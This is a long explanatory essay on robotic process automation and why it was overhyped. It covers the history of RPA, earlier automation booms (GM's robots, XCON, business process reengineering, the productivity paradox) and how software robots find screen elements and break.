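# Robotic process automation: why it was overhyped and what its history suggests about automation bubbles

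## What software robots do and what was promised of them

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a fixed clerical procedure by operating other programs through their user interfaces, the same windows, buttons and fields that an office worker uses. A software robot, or bot, is one running copy of an RPA program, not a physical machine. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation*, equate one robot with one software licence, and their robot signs in to other systems with its own user name and password. Firms use robots mainly for routine office work in accounting, billing and customer service, according to *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020). *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language* (2023) dates RPA's entry into the mainstream to around 2015. By then, vendors had spent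 some years selling it as a cheap replacement for clerical labour, including labour that firms had already moved offshore.

### Why office workers copy data between programs

A large organisation runs hundreds of programs, bought at different times, for different departments, from different makers. Most cannot pass data to one another, so people transfer it by hand. In this "swivel-chair" work, as the trade calls it, someone takes information from one system, such as email, applies a few rules and types the result into another. *Robotic Process Automation* (Wewerka and Reichert, 2020) reviewed 63 publications on the subject, 15 of them case studies, and found that firms automated swivel-chair processes more often than any other kind.

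*How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?* (Murty, Dadlani and Das, 2022) measured how fragmented this work is by recording the computer use of 137 people at three Fortune 500 companies for up to five weeks. Most of the teams did finance, personnel, supply-chain or similar support work. The average person switched between programs or websites nearly 1,200 times a day. At one consumer goods company, a single supply-chain transaction took each person involved about 350 switches among 22 programs and websites. People needed a little over two seconds to find their place again after each switch, which added up to just under four hours a week, not counting the copying itself. Murty founded a company that sells this kind of measuring software and so has an interest in the result.

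Figures for the time spent copying data are less reliable. Frends' *State of Integration & AI 2026* (2026) puts manual data work at 7.6 hours per employee per week. That figure is based on a survey of 611 managers in six northern European countries rather than on observation, and Frends sells software for connecting systems.

The obvious solution is to connect the systems through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data without using the screen. A programmer can use one to send an order or an invoice straight from one system to the next. According to *A Pilot Study of a Human-Readable Robotic Process Automation Language*, firms often do not do this because the work costs too much or the software licences do not allow it. The number of possible links also grows much faster than the number of programs. Joining 22 programs pair by pair could take up to 231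 connections (22 × 21 ÷ 2), though in practice many pairs have nothing to exchange.

A long-running survey of IT managers suggests that the gap has barely closed. APMdigest's *Failure to complete digital transformation initiatives will negatively impact revenue*, which reports an edition from about 2018, gives an average of 1,020 programs per organisation, 29 percent of them connected. The *2022 Connectivity Benchmark Report* (2022) gives 976 programs and 28 percent. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026), which draws on 1,050 IT managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, gives 957 and 27 percent. Salesforce owns MuleSoft, which sells integration software, so it has a commercial interest in publicising unconnected programs. A low share also doesn't prove a backlog, since many programs can do their job alone. Still, the share hardly changed in eight years,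 even though firms spent heavily on connecting their programs. The 2022 edition put average spending on custom integration at over $3.6 million per organisation.

The other obstacle is the IT department's backlog. According to MuleSoft's 2026 survey, IT teams spend 36 percent of their time designing, building and testing custom integrations, and 26 percent of IT projects in the previous year finished late. Willcocks and colleagues, drawing on studies of more than 130 IT departments, found that keeping old systems running took 30 to 70 percent of their effort and cost. An office manager's request for a link between systems that would save a few hours a week competes with all this work. Many such requests are too small to justify a developer's time, so staff keep copying the data by hand.

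### One clerk and one robot

An accounts clerk who enters supplier invoices opens an email in a shared mailbox and reads the supplier's name, invoice number, order number, date and amount from the attached invoice. The clerk then switches to the accounting system, finds the supplier, opens a blank form and types in the same details. If the amount matches the original order, the clerk saves the entry and files the email. If it doesn't, the clerk writes to the purchasing department or phones the supplier.

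A robot can take over the clerk's opening, typing, comparing and filing. Someone who knows the job first lays out the steps as a flowchart by dragging and linking icons on a screen, and the RPA product turns the chart into instructions. The robot then works through the same mailbox and accounting form that the clerk used, without any change to the accounting system. It finds each field by a stored description called a selector, so it may stop when a redesigned screen no longer matches that description.

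The clerk still handles the argument with the supplier and every other exception, meaning a case that the robot's rules do not cover or a technical fault that a person must sort out. The standards body of the IEEE, an engineers' association, included this division of labour in its 2017 definition of RPA, which describes software that delivers its result "with human exception management". Wewerka and Reichert found that phrase in none of the other definitions they collected.

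Invoices are hard for a software robot to read because its fixed rules need data in predictable places, and fifty suppliers may use fifty layouts. With rules alone, it can handle invoices that arrive in a standard form or as rows in a spreadsheet. For the rest, the firm needs either a person to read them or a separate program that recognises text in images.

How much a robot can save depends largely on where it runs. An attended robot runs on a worker's own computer and helps with part of a task. Our clerk might open an email, press a key, watch the robot fill in the form, and check the entry before saving it. An unattended robot runs on a server with nobody present. It could work through the mailbox overnight and leave a list of exceptions for the morning. Wewerka and Reichert add that an attended robot acts with the permissions of the person at the desk, while an unattended robot has its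 own. An attended robot shortens a task but still needs a worker present, so the promise to replace labour rested mostly on unattended robots. In *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) exclude desktop scripts that assist staff and reserve the term RPA for software that replaces some or all of the work.

### How RPA differs from neighbouring technologies

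The closest relative of a software robot is the macro, a short script that replays a series of steps, usually inside one program on one person's computer. A patient accounts clerk could write one to fill in the invoice form. When the British mobile operator Telefónica O2 first tried RPA in 2010, its IT staff assumed it was more macros. Wayne Butterfield, who ran the back office, recalled that they pictured "unsupported macros created by keyboard warriors in darkened rooms". *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) defines RPA as software that works on the screen layer, that a business user can set up, and that the firm manages from a central platform. Only central management really separates it from a macro. It lets a firm see which robots are running, control their passwords and keep a record of what they did, none of which is possible with a macro on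 somebody's desktop. According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch, 2025), robots also improve on older screen-recording tools by identifying a button as a button instead of clicking at a fixed position on the screen.

With an API integration, the supplier's system, or a program that reads the mailbox, would send the invoice data directly to the accounting system without filling in a form. Changes to a screen's layout would not affect this link, but both programs would need a suitable API and a programmer would have to write the connection. Many RPA products can also call APIs, so one automated procedure may use both methods.

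A workflow system, also sold as business process management (BPM) software, coordinates a whole process. It might register each invoice, route it to the right manager for approval, send a reminder after three days and release the payment. Willcocks and colleagues reproduce a comparison by the research firm Forrester in which BPM and RPA differ in purpose as well as method. Firms use BPM to reengineer a process by changing or removing steps, and software developers build a new application to run it. With RPA, operations staff automate the existing process in the firm's existing applications.

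Telefónica O2 automated the replacement of customers' SIM cards with both RPA and workflow software. The RPA trial took two weeks and the workflow team later took about three, so either tool could do the job. However, the workflow version needed IT developers, while the back office could reassign its own staff to build robots. This was a large part of RPA's appeal, but it also meant that a firm could automate a bad procedure without anyone asking whether the procedure should exist.

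A person writes an RPA robot's rules in advance, and the robot applies them the same way every time. On its own, a robot of the 2010s learned nothing from the invoices it processed. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, so it can cope with an invoice layout that nobody described to it. Firms often combine RPA with machine learning. Laakmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the uses of AI within RPA involve recognising text in documents, which is the missing step in the invoice example. Marketing blurred the distinction between them, and Laakmann and colleagues complain that industry calls all sorts of products AI regardless of the intelligence involved.

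### The vendors and the promise

Blue Prism, UiPath and Automation Anywhere dominate the history of RPA. Lacity and colleagues report that when Telefónica O2 invited bids in 2010, Blue Prism, a British firm, made the only true RPA offer, while the other five bidders proposed workflow systems. Daniel Dines, who founded UiPath in Romania, still runs it. Its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscription and maintenance contracts) was $1.998 billion at the end of October 2026, according to *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs 'exactness, governance, and trust'* (Dina, 2026). Automation Anywhere (2026), based in San Jose, California, now describes itself as a leader in "agentic automation", and in November it completed its purchase of Boost.ai, which makes conversational software. Both UiPath and Automation Anywhere have moved into AI agents, programs in which a language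 model chooses each action towards a goal instead of following a fixed script.

In the 2010s, these companies and their supporters promised more modest technology but quite ambitious economic gains. Willcocks and colleagues describe a personnel officer who sets up each new employee in a dozen systems, from payroll to the car park. A properly configured robot, they write, should do this "better, faster, and much cheaper". The firm would need fewer personnel officers for the same volume of work, and those who stayed would have more interesting jobs. Blue Prism sponsored the research, although the paper also warns about poor controls and projects that leave out the IT department. In a later interview on Digital Workforce's *How is intelligent process automation changing business*, Willcocks recalled that sellers had presented RPA as a "quick win", an "easily adoptable and relatively cheap tool"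 with a fast return.

The promise of scale was that operations staff could automate the many jobs too small for the IT department, which would steeply increase the number of processes worth automating. One publication in Wewerka and Reichert's review even claimed that a robot could do anything a person does with a mouse and keyboard.

The message about jobs was less consistent. *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* summarizes the promise as replacing the humans while leaving the information systems alone. Pat Geary, Blue Prism's marketing chief, said instead that people could move to "more intelligent decision-making tasks". A finance director could expect a smaller payroll and a clerk a better job, but the two are hard to reconcile for any one clerk unless the business is growing.

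### Four claims inside one word

To call RPA overhyped is to say that it delivered less than people were led to expect. But the expectations were of different kinds, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A robot performs a given procedure for less than the clerks did, once the firm has paid for the licence, the set-up, the upkeep and the handling of exceptions. A firm can check this from its costs before and after.
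2. A firm can automate enough procedures for the savings to matter to the whole business. The test is the number of procedures in live use. The number of robots is a poor substitute, because one robot can run several procedures in turn and one busy procedure can occupy many robots.
3. Robots replace jobs. Headcount and payroll decide this, at the firm and at any outsourcing provider that does its clerical work.
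4. The companies selling the software are worth what investors paid for them. Here the evidence is revenue, profit and share prices.

These claims are not always true together, as an example with invented numbers for the invoice clerk shows. If 1,000 invoices arrive each month and each takes four minutes, the clerk spends about 67 hours on them. A robot that completes four in five of them unaided saves some 53 hours, or a third of a full-time month. If the licence price is low enough, the first claim is easily true. If three clerks in three departments each get the same help, the robots together save one full-time equivalent (FTE), the amount of work one full-time employee does, and the firm may well report it as such. Yet each clerk still has two-thirds of a job to do, so the firm still employs three people unless it rearranges their work.

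The firm may also run out of procedures like this one after the first dozen, which would make the second claim false even if the first is true. The fourth claim depends on the price investors pay for a vendor's shares as much as on the product. A vendor's revenue can rise every year while its shares fall, if investors expected faster growth when they bought them. Robots could also save their users a lot of money while the vendors earned little, if a larger software company started giving away something similar.

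## Earlier automation booms in factories and offices, 1980 to 2000

Long before RPA, large companies spent heavily on labour-saving technology that often saved less than expected. Three American episodes are well documented: General Motors' factory robots, the rule-based programs called expert systems, and business process reengineering, in which firms redesigned office work around their computers. During the same years, economists argued about why computers seemed to do so little for productivity.

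### General Motors' robots and its plant with Toyota

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, according to a 1997 project at the University of Texas at Austin, and many American car executives blamed the difference on wages. General Motors (GM) lost $763 million in 1980, only the second loss in its 72-year history. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* recounts that GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, returned from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production and help cut up to two years from the company's five-year production cycle.

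Smith's hopes went well beyond Saginaw. According to the Tuck School of Business case study *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, he believed robots could "do anything" and warned the car workers' union that every extra dollar in wages made a thousand more robots look practical. The case study puts the cost of the programme at $40 billion to $45 billion. Assembly Magazine describes the $40 billion as GM's total capital spending, including new plants, so the robots themselves cost less than the usual figure suggests.

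GM's showpiece was the Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles for moving parts, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. IndustryWeek reports that during early production, robots smashed into cars, computers sent faulty instructions that put body parts on the wrong vehicles, and lines stood idle for hours while technicians debugged the software. The monitoring equipment produced more data than workers had time to read.

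By 1985, GM's internal reports showed that four years of heavy spending had not narrowed the Japanese cost advantage. In 1986 the company made 11.7 cars per employee, while Ford made 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. The Toyota figure exaggerates the gap, because GM made over two-thirds of its own parts, so it employed many people whose Japanese counterparts worked for suppliers. Ford is a fairer comparison, and GM was well behind Ford too. GM's share of the American market fell from 48 to 36 percent under Smith, though robots can hardly explain all of that decline. In 1986 GM's own finance chief pointed out that the $34.7 billion it planned to invest over the next few years would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan.

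Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at several car makers, traced part of the problem to accounting. GM's cost system showed a saving whenever a worker left the assembly line. But an automated plant needed technicians, who cost more than the line workers they replaced. It also needed so much capital that it could earn a return only by running at full capacity, and some of GM's new plants were running at half.

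In 1984 GM also opened a joint plant with Toyota, NUMMI, in a factory at Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years before. Toyota ran the plant. Fremont had been one of GM's worst factories for productivity and quality, with about a quarter of its workers absent and more than 700 grievances outstanding when it closed. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, reports that 85 percent of the workers NUMMI hired came from the old plant, and that the same union represented them. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Absenteeism averaged 2.5 percent, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years.

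Toyota organised NUMMI's workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a defect. *Failure Reasons*, from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that Toyota did not turn NUMMI into a high-tech factory like Hamtramck. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to work out how each job should be done, but NUMMI had none. Its teams wrote a standard for every task, down to the second, and kept revising it.

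The contrast between robots and teamwork does not fully explain NUMMI's gains. Workers there all agreed that they worked harder than they had under GM, so some of the gains came from effort. Toyota had also designed the car, and people who had lost their jobs when Fremont closed had good reason to make the new plant succeed. Adler accepts that a single case cannot prove a theory.

*Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) reports a broader survey, of 70 assembly plants belonging to 24 companies. "Lean" plants, which hold little spare stock and depend on their workers to solve problems as they arise, needed fewer hours per car and had fewer defects. MacDuffie and Krafcik argue that advanced equipment also contributes more in such plants. In a traditional plant, specialists or the vendor's staff usually get a new machine working,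 then take what they have learned to the next site. In a lean plant, the people who will operate the machine often do this work themselves, and they keep improving the machine for years.

Hamtramck eventually improved. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek in 1991 that the plant had contained so much unproved technology that "just removing it improved production and efficiency". Defects per vehicle fell 73 percent between 1986 and 1991, and productivity rose 65 percent. Tibbitts gave most of the credit to employee involvement.

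### XCON and the market for expert systems

While GM was installing robots, other companies were trying to automate the judgement of skilled office staff with expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules, which programmers collect by questioning specialists. Johnson's *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, a report for the consultancy Ovum, presented expert systems as the successor to a series of innovations, including time-sharing and the personal computer, that had each opened new markets.

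The most famous expert system in business was XCON, originally called R1, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers ordered its VAX computers as sets of parts, about 90 in a typical system. Technical editors had to check every order for missing or incompatible parts, and their checks had become a bottleneck. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job before it turned to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

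McDermott's program took a customer's order, worked out what to add or substitute, and drew diagrams showing where each component should go. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that Digital's factories had used it regularly since January 1980. Unlike GM's robots, XCON did the job its owner had bought it for. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University.

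XCON was hard to maintain. The first version had about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly a dozen rules every working day. Digital kept bringing out new machines and parts, and a new part could make old rules wrong. Rules also depended on one another, so correcting one could alter the effect of others. Soloway and colleagues judged XCON's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly hard to change. Digital developed a new programming language, RIME, largely to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

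Digital could justify this work because thousands of orders a year went through a single system. Few companies had a decision that was so frequent and so valuable. *AI memories*, a recollection of the period from Software Memories, describes a 1984 conference where a United Airlines speaker said that a pricing system built in-house was bringing in more than $100 million a year. By contrast, the standard demonstration from Teknowledge, a vendor of expert-system software, was a program of about 40 rules that recommended wines.

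Companies that sold equipment for the boom fared much worse than Digital, which was still using XCON to configure its computers when their market collapsed. Many developers wrote expert systems in Lisp, a programming language that ordinary computers of the early 1980s ran slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both offshoots of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built expensive computers designed to run it. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and the market for the specialised machines collapsed. Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

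### Hammer and the invoices that Ford abolished

Michael Hammer, a consultant who had taught computer science at MIT, argued in *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (1990) that heavy spending on computers had disappointed largely because firms used them to speed up procedures that dated from before the computer. He called this "paving the cow paths". His main example was a department that did the same work as the invoice clerk in the previous section.

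In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America. Managers thought new computer systems and a tidier process would let them cut the number by about 20 percent, to 400. Then they looked at Mazda, where five people did this work. After allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford calculated that its own department was five times as large as it should be, which implies a target of about 100.

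Under the old system, purchasing sent Ford's accounts payable department a copy of each order, the warehouse sent a record of what had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk had to match 14 items of data across the three documents before Ford would pay. This was quick when everything agreed, but the clerks spent most of their time on mismatches, holding up payment while they found the cause.

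Ford solved the problem by eliminating invoices. A buyer entered each order in a shared database. When the goods arrived, a clerk at the receiving dock checked the database for a matching order, then either accepted the goods and recorded the delivery or sent them back. The computer compared the part number, unit of measure and supplier code in the order and delivery records, and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this system, it reduced the staff by 75 percent instead of 20. The same cut across the whole department would leave about 125 people, close to the target implied by the comparison with Mazda.

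A software robot would still have left the mismatches, which made up most of the work, to a clerk. The redesign prevented most mismatches, but it needed changes that nobody in accounts payable had the authority to make. Ford found that redesigning the department alone was futile because purchasing and the receiving dock created its work. Suppliers had to adapt too. At least one had built its own accounts around invoices, so it kept printing them and threw them away.

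The 75 percent figure is the cut in one department's staff, not Ford's net saving. Dock clerks now had to use terminals and decide whether to accept deliveries, and buyers had to enter correct payment details. Hammer does not say how much time this took. He also sold advice on reengineering and naturally picked cases that had gone well.

Another of Hammer's cases shows why speeding up existing steps may achieve very little. An unnamed insurer found that an application spent 22 days in its offices but was worked on for only 17 minutes, so faster typing could save only part of those 17 minutes. Mutual Benefit Life had passed each application through as many as 30 steps and 19 people. It changed the process by giving the whole job to a single "case manager" supported by an expert system. The typical processing time fell from between 5 and 25 days to between 2 and 5, and the company eliminated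 100 field office positions.

### Why reengineering often failed too

Hammer's idea spread quickly. A 1994 survey by CSC Index, a consultancy that sold reengineering, found that 69 percent of American companies had a reengineering project, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Business Process Reengineering*. *Revisiting Reengineering*, in strategy+business, puts the reengineering consulting business at $50 billion by the same year.

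Many of these projects fell short. In their 1993 book, *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and the consultant James Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50 to 70 percent of attempts did not achieve the dramatic results intended. strategy+business later cited unnamed studies in which at least 70 percent of projects had made things worse. That is a harsher claim, because a firm that aimed to cut its costs by half and managed a fifth would count as a failure for Hammer and Champy but would still be better off. Neither figure is solid enough to establish a true failure rate, but even the founders' estimate implies that a manager who copied Ford had at least an even chance of being disappointed.

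Thomas Davenport, who had helped develop reengineering alongside Hammer and Champy, became one of its sharpest critics. In *Reengineering*, Davenport and Stoddard (1994) still considered it a powerful way to change a business but complained that the popular literature had relied "more heavily on hype than on research". Davenport went further in 1995, arguing in a cover story for the first issue of the magazine *Fast Company* that the movement had forgotten about people. He had changed his mind largely because firms used reengineering to justify redundancies. In about 1994 the telephone company Pacific Bell announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. Davenport was advising the company and knew that its new processes were far too incomplete to show how many people it would need.

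Hammer and Champy also apologised in public. Hammer admitted he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension", according to Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Reengineering Is Coming*.

strategy+business adds a more technical criticism. Programmers expect to spend about half their effort finding and fixing errors. Hammer, although trained as a computer scientist, told companies that reengineering was all or nothing and that they could not do it in small steps. A firm that replaces an entire process at once has little opportunity to find out which parts of the new one don't work, and its managers are under pressure to pretend that they all do.

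Ford would still have saved far less by computerising its old process, the approach Hammer attacked. But these failures show that redesigning a process was much riskier and required several departments to agree to change at once. After a decade of such projects, managers might understandably welcome a product that left the existing process unchanged.

### Solow's remark and the electric motor

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, made the best-known comment on computers and productivity in a 1987 book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, in which Stephen Cohen and John Zysman argued that "Programmable Automation" had brought a revolution in manufacturing and that American industry was failing to exploit it. They added that they did not need to show any break in productivity growth,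 since that would depend on how well firms used the technology. Solow called this a cop-out. He noted that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, although everyone felt that they were living through a technological revolution.

American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 percent between 1979 and 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Economists have long suspected that the statistics measure services badly, which would hide some of the gains in offices. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, examined a simpler explanation for the slowdown, that computers made up only a small part of the economy's capital. There is good support for this. Computers supplied about half a percent of the services that American businesses obtained from their equipment in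 1979 and only 4.9 percent in 1985, though the share reached 13.8 percent by 1990.

The economic historian Paul David proposed another explanation in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He compared the computer with the electric motor, which had also taken decades to affect productivity. Around 1900, some twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to a figure of David's quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!).

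Much of the history behind this argument comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Machines had to stand in rows under the shafts. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire floor.

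The first factories to use electricity kept their belts and shafts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts. The mill now got cheap power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change. Later, factories moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Factories could do without the shafts only when they adopted "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

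The large gains came from redesigning factories once the shafts had gone. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that buildings no longer had to support heavy machinery overhead, so firms could build lighter, single-storey factories. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through faster, and could change one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

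Factory owners delayed partly because their old buildings still worked, and scrapping them for a somewhat better layout would have lost money. Grid power also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

Rearranging the factory was not enough by itself either. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave American firms a strong reason to use labour better. In Britain, labour costs in manufacturing rose at about the same rate, yet output per unit of labour and capital grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience coping with high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines.

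Like Hammer, David argued that a new technology pays off fully only when people reorganise the work around it. But David's version is harder to test, because anyone can say of a disappointing technology that its users have not yet reorganised, and for a long time no evidence will prove them wrong. American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s, which fitted David's analogy, but David and Wright warned against using the analogy as a forecast. They wrote that the history of the electric motor could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity must eventually follow.

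## How a software robot works and why it breaks, 2001 to 2012

When Alastair Bathgate and David Moss founded Blue Prism in Britain in 2001, programmers had already spent more than fifteen years writing scripts that operated other programs through their screens. They first did this with mainframe computers, and testers later did it to check new software. Both groups found that their scripts stopped working when somebody changed a screen. Blue Prism and its rivals made the technique easier to use and supervise, but their robots still depended on screens that other people could change.

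### From mainframe terminals to software robots

In the 1970s, office staff used mainframes, large central computers, through terminals that displayed only text. Personal computers later replaced the terminals and ran emulators, programs that showed the same text in a window. In 1984, IBM introduced HLLAPI, an interface that let other programs on the PC operate the emulator (Sipples, 2004, *Terminal Termination Technologies*). With commands such as "Send Key" and "Copy Field to String", a program could type into the mainframe's forms and read the results. Instantiations' *What is EHLLAPI?*, a guide to the interface's successor, calls such a program a "programmed operator". The mainframe software needed no changes because it received the same signals as from a person at a terminal.

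Programmers called this screen scraping, and it soon got a bad reputation. Sipples, an IBM software architect, blamed the way companies used it. Their programmers mixed the screen-driving instructions into large business applications, which support staff then installed on every PC. Whenever a mainframe programmer added a field to, say, the order-entry screen, every copy failed, and the company had to correct the application and reinstall it everywhere. Some companies went back to the green screens, while others began expensive rewrites of their mainframe software, many of which failed. Sipples argued that screen access had since become practical again, partly because companies were changing their old mainframe screens less often. IBM was selling screen-access software, but his point about stable screens applies to RPA too.

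Graphical interfaces made the job harder. A mainframe screen is a grid of characters, so a program can find the account number by its row and column. On a graphical screen, windows move and overlap, so a simple mouse macro that clicks at fixed coordinates can miss its target. O'Reilly's *Why you should care about robotic process automation* gives the example of a dialog box that covers the "OK" button and stops such a script.

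Software testers needed something sturdier, because they had to repeat the same clicks on every new version of a program. Their tools recorded a tester's actions and replayed them. To find a button, many tools used an "object repository", a list that links a name such as "OK Button" to the properties that identify it on the screen. Mathur, Miles and Du (2015) complain in *Adaptive Automation* that writing and maintaining such tests often took more time than running them saved. They worked for a testing firm and were proposing a remedy, but the problem was well known in their trade.

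RPA products find buttons and fields in much the same way as automated software tests do. They differ mainly in purpose. A test checks whether one program works, while a robot carries data between several programs to get a job done.

Two of Blue Prism's future rivals started soon after it did. Automation Anywhere began in San Jose in 2003 as Tethys Solutions and took its present name in 2010. UiPath began in Bucharest in 2005 as DeskOver and did not release its first product line for automating back-office work until 2013. In 2012 the research firm HfS still knew of no other company in Blue Prism's market. *Robotic Automation Emerges as a Threat to Traditional Low-Cost Outsourcing* (Fersht and Slaby, 2012) attracted attention for its claims about cost, but it also described how Blue Prism's software worked.

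### Building a robot for the invoice clerk

Blue Prism's product had four main components in 2012, each building on the one before. Suppose a firm uses them to automate the invoice clerk's job described earlier, for suppliers who send invoices as standard spreadsheets.

The first component, Application Modeller, lists the parts of the screen that the robot will use. The builder opens the accounting system, points at each field and button, and names it. Some other products can record the clerk doing the job once and turn the recording into steps. This is quicker, but Laakmann and colleagues warn that a recording follows the "happy path", on which nothing goes wrong, and may miss exceptional cases.

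Behind the picture on the screen, most programs keep their windows and fields in a tree. The invoice window contains a panel, and the panel contains text boxes and buttons. Windows and web browsers let other programs read this tree, partly so that screen-reading software can describe a page to blind users. A robot uses it to find the right field. UiPath's *About Selectors* explains that a selector starts with the application's top window and ends with the element the robot needs. An invented selector for the invoice-number box might look like this:

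```
<wnd app='ledger.exe' title='Enter invoice' />
<wnd ctrlname='invoiceDetails' />
<ctrl name='Invoice number' role='editable text' />
```

The first line identifies the window by its program and title, the second the panel inside it, and the third the text box by its name and type. The robot searches the tree every time it needs the box, so the selector still works if someone moves the window. If any line matches nothing, the search fails.

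UiPath advises builders to choose properties that stay the same. If the accounting system put the supplier's name in the window title, a selector containing the full title would work for only one supplier. The builder could drop the title, replace the changing part with a pattern, or accept a near match. But a selector that is too loose may match two windows. When nothing else distinguishes two text boxes, the builder may have to identify one by its position, such as the second in the panel.

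In the second component, Object Studio, the builder combines these elements into reusable actions such as "log in", "open a blank invoice" and "enter the details". To enter the details, the robot reads each value from the spreadsheet, stores it and types it into the matching box. A careful builder also has the robot read the box afterwards to check that it holds the right value.

Process Studio, the third component, links the actions in a flowchart and adds the business rules. The main rule here is that the invoice amount must match the order. The clerk might accept a difference of one penny, or recognise that the supplier has added a delivery charge, but the builder must decide in advance what the robot should do in each case.

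The fourth component, Control Room, runs the finished robots on a schedule or when another system triggers them. Blue Prism also supplied modules for password storage, reporting and auditing. The robot gets its user name and password from a protected store, so nobody has to write them into the flowchart. It logs what it did to each invoice, which lets an auditor trace an entry later.

Unattended robots usually work through a queue, in which each invoice is waiting, in progress, finished or marked as an exception. Several robots can share a queue if each one reserves an invoice before starting. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) distinguishes business exceptions from application exceptions. An amount that doesn't match the order is a business exception, which the clerk must deal with. A time-out in the accounting system is an application exception,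 so the robot may try again. If an invoice fails because of a business exception, the robot should log the failure, prepare the applications for the next invoice and carry on.

Trying again can cause an error. If the connection drops just after the accounting system has saved an invoice, the robot may enter the same invoice twice. It therefore needs an extra step that searches for the invoice number before each attempt.

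Fersht and Slaby report that users without a software engineering background could learn the tools, but that a first robot typically took three to four months from analysis to prototype and another month to test. Later robots often took six to eight weeks. An outsourcing firm's first robot handled 49 percent of its process at launch and 70 percent after four more weeks of work. The firm considered 80 percent the best target. Builders therefore spent much of their time on cases that a recording of one successful run would have missed.

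### Remote desktops and the use of pictures

Selectors depend on the tree of screen elements, which a robot cannot always reach. Many firms run an application on a remote server and send only a picture of its screen to the worker's computer. Staff at an outsourcing provider often use a client's systems this way. The robot can find the window that holds the picture, but it cannot use selectors to find the buttons and text boxes inside, because they are only pixels.

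One solution is image matching. The builder saves a small picture of the "Save" button, and the robot searches the screen for a similar patch and clicks its centre. This can work with almost any program, but a new colour scheme, font size or screen resolution may prevent a match. Mathur and colleagues found that, in testing, rounding a button's corners or moving it by a single pixel could break a script. A selector would usually still work after either change.

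To get data out of the picture, the robot needs text recognition, which can confuse similar characters, such as 3 and 8. If it reads £330 on an invoice as £380, the error may go unnoticed because both amounts are plausible. Builders can avoid searching the picture by having the robot use the keyboard, for example pressing Tab three times to reach the amount box. If someone later adds a box before that one, the robot enters the amount in the wrong box.

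UiPath's current software has a type of selector for remote automation, so builders no longer always have to rely on pictures.

### Changes that stop a robot

In research on software testing, the most common cause of broken tests is a small change to the screen. Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, recorded tests for eight web applications and ran them on 453 successive versions, repairing each test whenever it broke. Of the 1,065 breakages, 74 percent occurred because a test could no longer find part of the page. In one application, the developers had renamed a field from "user_name" to "AdminUsername" between two minor versions, which would not have stopped a person from typing in the same box. These were software tests, so the percentages may not apply to RPA, but a robot's selector would fail for the same reason.

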